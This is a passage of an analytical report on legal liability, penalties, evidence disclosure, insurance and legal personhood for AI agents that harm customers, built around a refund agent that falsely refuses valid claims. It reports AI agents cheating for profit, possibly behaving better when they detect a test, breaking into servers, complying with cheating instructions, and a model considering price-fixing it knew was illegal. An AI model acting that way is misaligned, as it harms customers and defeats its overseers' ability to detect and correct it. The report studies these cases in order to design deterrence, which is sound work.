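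Most EU countries have no equally broad process, so the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes a bigger difference there. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, if possible in a form that is easy to understand.

The directive also lets courts presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

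- The product was defective, if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the product obviously malfunctioned, or it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The defect caused the harm, if the claimant has established the defect and the harm is typical of it.
- Either or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

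Someone whose kettle scalded her after an agent had dismissed the crack could try to use these rules against the agent's makers. A customer who has lost only her $40 cannot, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. (A correction published in May 2026 also brought its start forward by a day, to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.)

Two other EU laws are more useful to her. Under the Representative Actions Directive, a court can order the retailer to disclose more evidence if a consumer association brings a collective action and already has some. Data protection law also lets her request a free copy of the personal data the retailer holds about her. Her copy won't show how the agent treated anyone else, but customers who compare their copies may find the same false policy in all of them.

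The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says suppliers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for businesses that use the systems. The logs could help people who were refused credit or overcharged for health insurance, even if they lost only money, but a duty to keep logs does not by itself entitle customers to see them. The logging rules won't help with refunds, which are not on the high-risk list. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems in use before the duties start in December 2027 are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

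Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, including when they ask for a refund. A customer who knows that an agent handled her claim also knows which records to ask for.

### Proof from numbers

A claimant who has the outcomes of all similar claims may not need to know what happened inside the agent. In the refund-desk example, staff refused 2% of valid claims and the agent refuses 20%. Of every 20 customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, staff would have paid about 18. Each of the 20 therefore has roughly a 90% chance of having lost money because of the switch to the agent, and a civil claim generally requires only a probability above 50%.

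The retailer could reply that something else changed at the same time, such as its products or the number of fraudulent claims. Comparing the agent's refund decisions with those at a branch where staff still handled refunds would help test that, but it would not show whether the agent was following a strategy or using a faulty database.

According to Mondaq, the EU's highest court held in *Boston Scientific* (2015) that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. A court might not extend this reasoning to refunds, since a failed pacemaker can kill someone.

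People without access to the records can send test requests in pairs, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Suppose a consumer group finds 200 customers with faulty goods and matches them into 100 pairs with similar claims. In each pair, one customer, chosen at random, adds that she will ask her bank to reverse the payment if the retailer refuses. The agent treats both customers the same way in 64 pairs. In 30 pairs it refuses only the customer who made no threat, and in six it refuses only the customer who made one. If the threat made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

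A wrong deadline in a database would affect both customers equally, so it would not produce that result. The test is therefore good evidence of a strategy, but not of who chose it. An agent that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so the requests should look like ordinary complaints.

### Identifiers, logs and their costs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers and that businesses keep logs of what the agents do. An identifier on a refusal email could lead an investigator to the deployer, the agent builder, the model version and the relevant log. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

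Identifiers would help most when victims don't know whose agent harmed them. The cloud company in the Singapore hypothetical might never find out that Alice's agent broke into its servers. The customer with the cracked kettle already knows which shop refused to pay her, so the logs would help her more.

Logs raise privacy concerns because they contain customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details. EU law limits how much personal data businesses may keep and for how long. But calculating a refusal rate does not require names, and a court can have them removed before anyone else sees the files.

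The cost of storage is a weak objection. At 100 kilobytes each, 100,000 claims take up 10 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to store. Having lawyers and experts review them costs far more, so it makes sense to begin with a random sample.

Businesses may also object that their instructions and software are trade secrets. Courts can limit who sees them, and the directive requires that judges have this power. The order against UnitedHealth left out the source code. A customer in a refund dispute rarely needs the source code, since she would learn more from the instructions and the outcomes.

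The hardest problem is that a business can protect itself by keeping fewer records. In US federal courts, a business normally has to preserve evidence only once it can expect a lawsuit, and the most severe penalties for losing electronic records apply only if it intended to deprive the other side of them. A retailer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing left when customers discover the pattern. The directive has a similar weakness, because its disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". English customers generally have six years to sue, so even logs kept for six months may be gone by the time they do.

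Keeping every message for six years would give customers the evidence they need but greatly reduce privacy. A better rule would require businesses to keep the agent's instructions, the model version and anonymous records of outcomes for as long as customers can sue, and let them delete the conversations sooner.

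## Which penalties and rules would deter the harm?

A penalty deters a business from cheating if it costs the business more, on average, than the cheating earns. Making the business repay only the customers who complain is not enough, because most victims of a false refusal never complain. Larger penalties can make up for this, and so can rules that help more victims claim. Some scholars would also penalize the agent itself.

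### The price of getting caught

Over a quarter, the invented retailer withholds $800,000 and repays $40,000 to the 1,000 customers who contest their refusals, so it gains $760,000 from the misconduct. To remove that gain, it would have to pay those 1,000 customers the full $800,000. Only one victim in 20 contests a refusal, so each would receive 20 times her loss, or $800.

A fine works in the same way. If a regulator has a 10% chance of acting, it must threaten a fine of more than $7.6 million for the average cost to the retailer to exceed its $760,000 gain. In the UK, the CMA could fine this retailer up to $20 million, which is enough if the chance of it acting is more than 3.8%. But if the agent would run for a year before anyone stopped it, the gain would be $3.04 million, and the chance would have to exceed 15.2%.

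The general rule is to set damages at the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer will have to pay for it. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) gives the example of a firm that could change its operations to reduce the expected damage from toxic leaks by $10,000. If the firm has a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak, the change saves it $2,500, so it will reject the change if it costs $5,000, even though the reduction in harm is worth more than that. Multiplying damages by four restores the full $10,000 incentive.

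Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the rule to the extra damages that US courts sometimes add to compensation. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award these damages if and only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts normally require outrageous conduct instead, a test poorly suited to harm that no person chose. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, would drop that requirement. The retailer could then owe punitive damages even if none of its managers had known about the false policy, which would give it a reason to test the agent before using it.

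### Limits of the multiplier

Nobody knows the exact chance of getting caught, and it depends on what the company does. Suppose it is 10% for a retailer whose agent wrongly refuses 20,000 claims, but 5% for one whose agent wrongly refuses 10,000. A penalty of ten times the gain would remove the expected profit from the larger scheme. The smaller scheme brings in $380,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $3.8 million penalty, which costs $190,000 on average, so the retailer would still expect to make money from an agent that cheated half as many customers.

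A court could use a different multiplier in each case, but Craswell points out that few legal systems do. US competition law, for example, triples everyone's damages. If the same rule applied to refunds and only 1,000 customers claimed, the retailer would pay $120,000 and keep $680,000.

Larger awards also attract more claims. If 2,000 victims came forward for $800 each, the retailer would pay $1.6 million, twice what it withheld, and some people would be tempted to claim falsely that a kettle had cracked. Overpaying matters little where a business can avoid every penalty by following a clear rule, but it matters more where even a careful business makes mistakes. If each error cost 20 times the refund, a retailer might stop using a good agent that wrongly refused 20 out of 100,000 claims.

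The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but the customer with the cracked kettle would need $760 on top of her $40, or 19 times as much. Calandrillo calls the ceiling arbitrary. The Court does allow more when the loss is small or hard to detect. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), an appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, 37 times their compensation. It did so partly because the motel might escape paying other guests, but the motel's managers also knew about the bedbugs.

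A customer would also need more than a broken contract to win punitive damages, since a breach alone rarely leads to them in the US or England. English courts can award them for some torts if the defendant calculated that its profit would exceed any compensation. The refund agent may have made that calculation, but no person at the retailer did.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that penalties meant to punish as well as deter often fall on a company's shareholders and customers, while the employees at fault lose nothing.

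### Strict liability and the choice to use an agent

Under a negligence rule, a business that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains that careful drivers drive too much under this rule because they owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, and so ignore the extra accidents that come with driving more miles. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident, so they weigh the benefit of each trip against its risk.

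The same applies to a business deciding how much to use an AI agent. Suppose the refund agent saves 70 cents in staff time per request, and checking it properly costs 50 cents per request. Even with proper checks, the agent wrongly refuses one request in 100, which costs customers an average of 40 cents per request. Staff would make no mistakes.

| Per request | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
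| Saving in staff time | 70 cents | 70 cents |
| Cost of checking | −50 cents | −50 cents |
| Payments to customers | 0 | −40 cents |
| Retailer's gain | 20 cents | −20 cents |

If care costs *x* and leaves a probability *p* of a harm *h*, each use of the agent costs society *x* + *ph*. Under a negligence rule, a careful business pays only *x*, so it may use the agent even when using staff would cost society less.

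The table assumes that every victim claims. The retailer already owes its customers the money whether or not it was at fault. But if only 5% of them claim, it pays 2 cents per request instead of 40 and still gains by using the agent. Strict liability therefore does little by itself to deter harm when losses are small. It would matter more when the victim has a large loss and so a strong reason to sue, like the cloud company in the Singapore hypothetical.

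Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a court applying it has to measure the harm, but not work out how much care would have been best or how much the defendant took. Courts can hardly observe some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the mirror or how many hours an agent builder spends rewording instructions. Strict liability leads to more claims, but each is likely to be simpler, so Shavell finds no clear difference in the total cost of litigation.

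Competition among shops will not solve the problem unless shoppers know which shops treat people fairly. Shavell's 1980 article uses the example of restaurants and food poisoning. If diners cannot tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. Likewise, someone buying a kettle does not know how the shop's agent will treat her if the kettle arrives cracked.

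US courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. AI agents show why this requirement is odd, since the case for strict liability would weaken as more businesses adopted them, even though the total harm would grow.

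### Who should pay first?

Economists often favour putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For false refusals, that is usually the retailer, which can compare its refusal rate with last year's in a few minutes. The retailer also has the customers' money, so if the developer had to pay instead, the retailer would still have a reason to choose an agent that cheats.

When one model causes the same harm at many retailers, it may be better for the developer to fix the model than for each retailer to check it. If 1,000 retailers each had to spend $20,000 on checks, the total would be $20 million, so a developer that could correct the model for $5 million should do so. But it has little reason to if its contracts leave every loss with the retailers. A law could let customers claim compensation from the retailer and prevent the developer from using its contracts to avoid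 paying the retailer its share.

A fine deters a company only up to the value of its assets. A small company that builds AI agents and has $100,000 in assets would lose no more from a $7.6 million fine than from a $100,000 one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is a reason to put some liability on a richer company in the supply chain or to require insurance.

### What tougher rules would cost

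If the law punished an AI agent's mistakes more heavily than an employee's, businesses would pass some of the cost on to customers or stop using agents that help customers. A good refund agent can pay a valid claim at midnight, when no employee is at work. If it also makes fewer mistakes than staff, the heavier penalties would leave customers worse off. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests easing liability for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

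Small businesses have the strongest complaint. A $10,000 test adds 10 cents per request for a retailer that handles 100,000 requests, but $10 per request for a shop that handles 1,000. If the shop's agent wrongly refused 25 people who were each owed $800, the $20,000 bill might put it out of business.

The multiplier makes up for victims who are never paid, so a shop that discovers the problem and repays every customer it refused should owe each of them only $40, perhaps with interest. This rule would reduce the shop's burden and give a large retailer a reason to look for its agent's mistakes.

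### Joining small claims together

People decide whether to sue by weighing their own costs and losses, not the effect of a lawsuit on other businesses. Shavell's 2005 survey gives an example in which a victim has lost $100 and suing would cost $200, so she does not sue. If she were willing to sue, the injurer would spend $1 on care, which would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. The expected total cost, including litigation, would be $4 instead of $100.

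In a US class action, one customer can sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If the 19,000 unpaid customers won their $760,000, the retailer would lose its whole gain, and each customer would get about $27 if the lawyers took a third. Settlements often require people to fill in a claim form, and most do not, but a retailer that knows whose claims its agent refused could pay them directly.

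Many businesses prevent class actions by requiring customers, in the terms of sale, to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that they had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against such clauses. Hardly anyone will go to arbitration over $30, so such a clause can protect a dishonest retailer better than any defence it could raise in court.

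Lawyers have partly overcome arbitration clauses by filing thousands of claims at once, because the business usually pays most of the fees for each. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after customers had filed about 75,000 claims. Many other companies have since rewritten their clauses to slow such filings. Congress could ban the clauses for consumer disputes, but in 2017 it overturned a narrower rule that would have protected class actions against banks and lenders. The clauses do not stop regulators from suing.

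In the UK, a business cannot hold a consumer to an arbitration clause for a claim of £5,000 or less. But only competition law lets a representative claim compensation for a group of people who have not signed up, so a class action over prices would be easier to bring than one over refunds.

### Giving up the profit

Unjust enrichment is a separate legal ground on which a court can order someone to return a benefit she has no right to keep. It usually doesn't require fault, so it suits cases where an agent has made money for a business without anyone intending it to. It adds little for the refused refunds, because customers can already claim the same $760,000 under their contracts, and US courts often reject an unjust enrichment claim when a contract covers the dispute.

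Making a business give up what it gained from the harm matters more when that gain exceeds the customer's loss. Suppose a retailer's agent secretly sells customers' addresses for $5 each. The customers may be unable to prove any financial loss, but a court could order the retailer to hand over what it earned.

Courts are more cautious about taking profits from an ordinary breach of contract. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for using too much of a shared river and also to give up $1.8 million of its gains. Nebraska had recklessly ignored the risk that it would break the agreement. A manager who had never heard of the false policy was not reckless in that sense.

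Having to surrender profits also cannot deter anyone who expects to keep them most of the time. If the retailer has a 10% chance of giving up its $760,000, it still makes $684,000 on average by cheating.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can strengthen deterrence if safer businesses pay less for it, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues. It can also weaken deterrence by covering harm the business would otherwise have prevented. US courts often refuse to let a business insure against returning money it was never entitled to, so the retailer would probably have to pay the refunds itself.

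The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This coverage may not last. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering others for agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) found in July that nobody yet knew how many would.

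Verisk's exclusions concern injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so they would make little difference to a shopper who has lost only money. Errors and omissions policies are more relevant to her because they cover financial losses caused by a business's mistakes. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion of almost any use of AI for these policies and for those that protect directors.

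A policy without an exclusion may not pay either. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) says that errors and omissions cover generally requires a wrongful act by the business, so proving that its agent went rogue is unlikely to be enough for a claim. Many policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Stewarts thinks businesses should argue that an agent's conduct is not intentional on their part, because intent is a state of a human mind.

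How much an insurer pays can depend heavily on whether it counts the harm as one event or many. Suppose a travel company's agent books 1,000 customers on the wrong trains, at a cost of $200 each, and the company must bear the first $10,000 of losses from each event. The insurer pays nothing if each booking is a separate event, but $190,000 if they all count as one.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for model errors, and the specialist Armilla tests a model before insuring it. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) mentions a property company that tried to insure its agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will cover small US businesses when their agents exceed their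 authority or act without a required approval.

Insurers worry most about many losses at once. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, quotes an Aon executive who thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But a fault in a widely used model could set off thousands of claims together, and insurers rely on claims being mostly independent.

Compulsory insurance would protect victims of businesses that cannot pay. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed that anyone operating a high-risk AI system should be strictly liable and carry insurance, much as drivers must, but the Commission did not adopt the idea. The main difficulty is that insurers might refuse to sell the cover. The requirement would then work as a ban, and small firms would probably be the first unable to get a policy.

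Researchers from Microsoft, Columbia University and elsewhere have proposed a substitute that does not depend entirely on insurers, called the Agentic Risk Standard (described in Lichtenberg (2026), *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). A neutral account holds an agent's fee until the agent has done its job. For riskier work, the agent's provider also puts up collateral, and an underwriter may promise to repay the user. The plan protects people who entrust money to an agent, but not customers on the other side of a deal. A regulator could adapt it by making retailers set aside the money from refused claims until somebody has checked a sample, so that an agent could not immediately count those refusals as profit.

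### Could the law punish the agent itself?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. By 2020 Parliament had changed its mind and said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

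The main objection to making an AI agent a separate legal person is that its owner could leave it with too little money to pay the people it harms. Suppose the retailer did this with its refund agent, gave it $10,000 and kept the savings. Customers who won a judgment for $760,000 would collect only $10,000. Businesses have done this with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs sued, the court held that this arrangement was not enough to make the owner pay personally.

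*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) nevertheless proposes that agents act through a new kind of company, the "A-corp". Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action would need a digital certificate linking it to the company, and anyone dealing with an agent could check the certificate against a public register.

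Proponents of A-corps accept that the law should often hold humans liable, but think this will not be enough as agents do more without supervision. If a Walmart employee attacked someone, punishing only Walmart would spare the employee, who could most easily have prevented the attack. Their plan does not depend on an agent being able to suffer or feel guilty, because an agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. An agent that can plan ahead should therefore avoid conduct that would make its A-corp lose those resources.

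Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had put into the company. For shell companies with no assets, they rely on courts' existing power to make owners pay personally when a company is underfunded or conceals a fraud. *Walkovszky* is evidence that this power may be too weak, and they would let courts use it more aggressively if necessary. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public, because some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an agent's car, cannot choose which agents they deal with.

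Andon Labs' tests give the proposal some support, because a few models turned down cartels after considering the risk of getting caught. The tests also show its weakness, because agents cheated where they saw no likely penalty. An A-corp running the refund desk would gain $760,000 from false refusals, just as the retailer does, so deterring it would take the same multiplied penalties.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers people who build AI systems with no traceable owner to escape taxes and regulation. It suggests giving ownership to whoever first takes control of such a system, and paying a bounty if the system is not worth owning. That might stop an abandoned agent, but it would not identify the person who profited from it.

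By contrast, the US state laws that deny AI systems personhood stop a business from treating its agent as a separate defendant. It is less clear whether these laws would prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Delaware's requirement that company directors be human is a more direct obstacle. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that members govern partly through software.

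### Agents that refuse to break the law

Penalties give people a reason to prevent harm, but the law could also require AI agents to be designed to refuse to cause it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025) because they worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and ignore the law. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, as an employee should, and that the law can place duties on an agent without giving it rights or making it a legal person.

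Law-following AI agents would restore a safeguard that businesses lose when they replace staff with AI. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, humans refused most instructions to cheat, while AI models usually complied. A law-following agent would refuse a manager's instruction to reject valid claims, which would protect customers even though only 5% of them complain.

Nobody gave the invented agent that order, so it would also have to reject illegal methods it came up with itself. Knowing the law is not enough. Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as illegal in its reasoning and later considered a price agreement anyway. A developer would have to train the model to act on what it knows, and somebody would have to test the finished agent by giving it a profit goal.

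The law is also often unclear. An agent that refused every doubtful instruction would be useless to many honest businesses, but customers would have little protection if it settled every doubt in its user's favour. Refunds for faulty goods are one of the easier cases, because a lawyer can write down most of the rules in advance. Pricing is harder because tacit collusion is legal, so an agent that obeyed competition law perfectly could still learn not to undercut its rivals, and customers would pay more.
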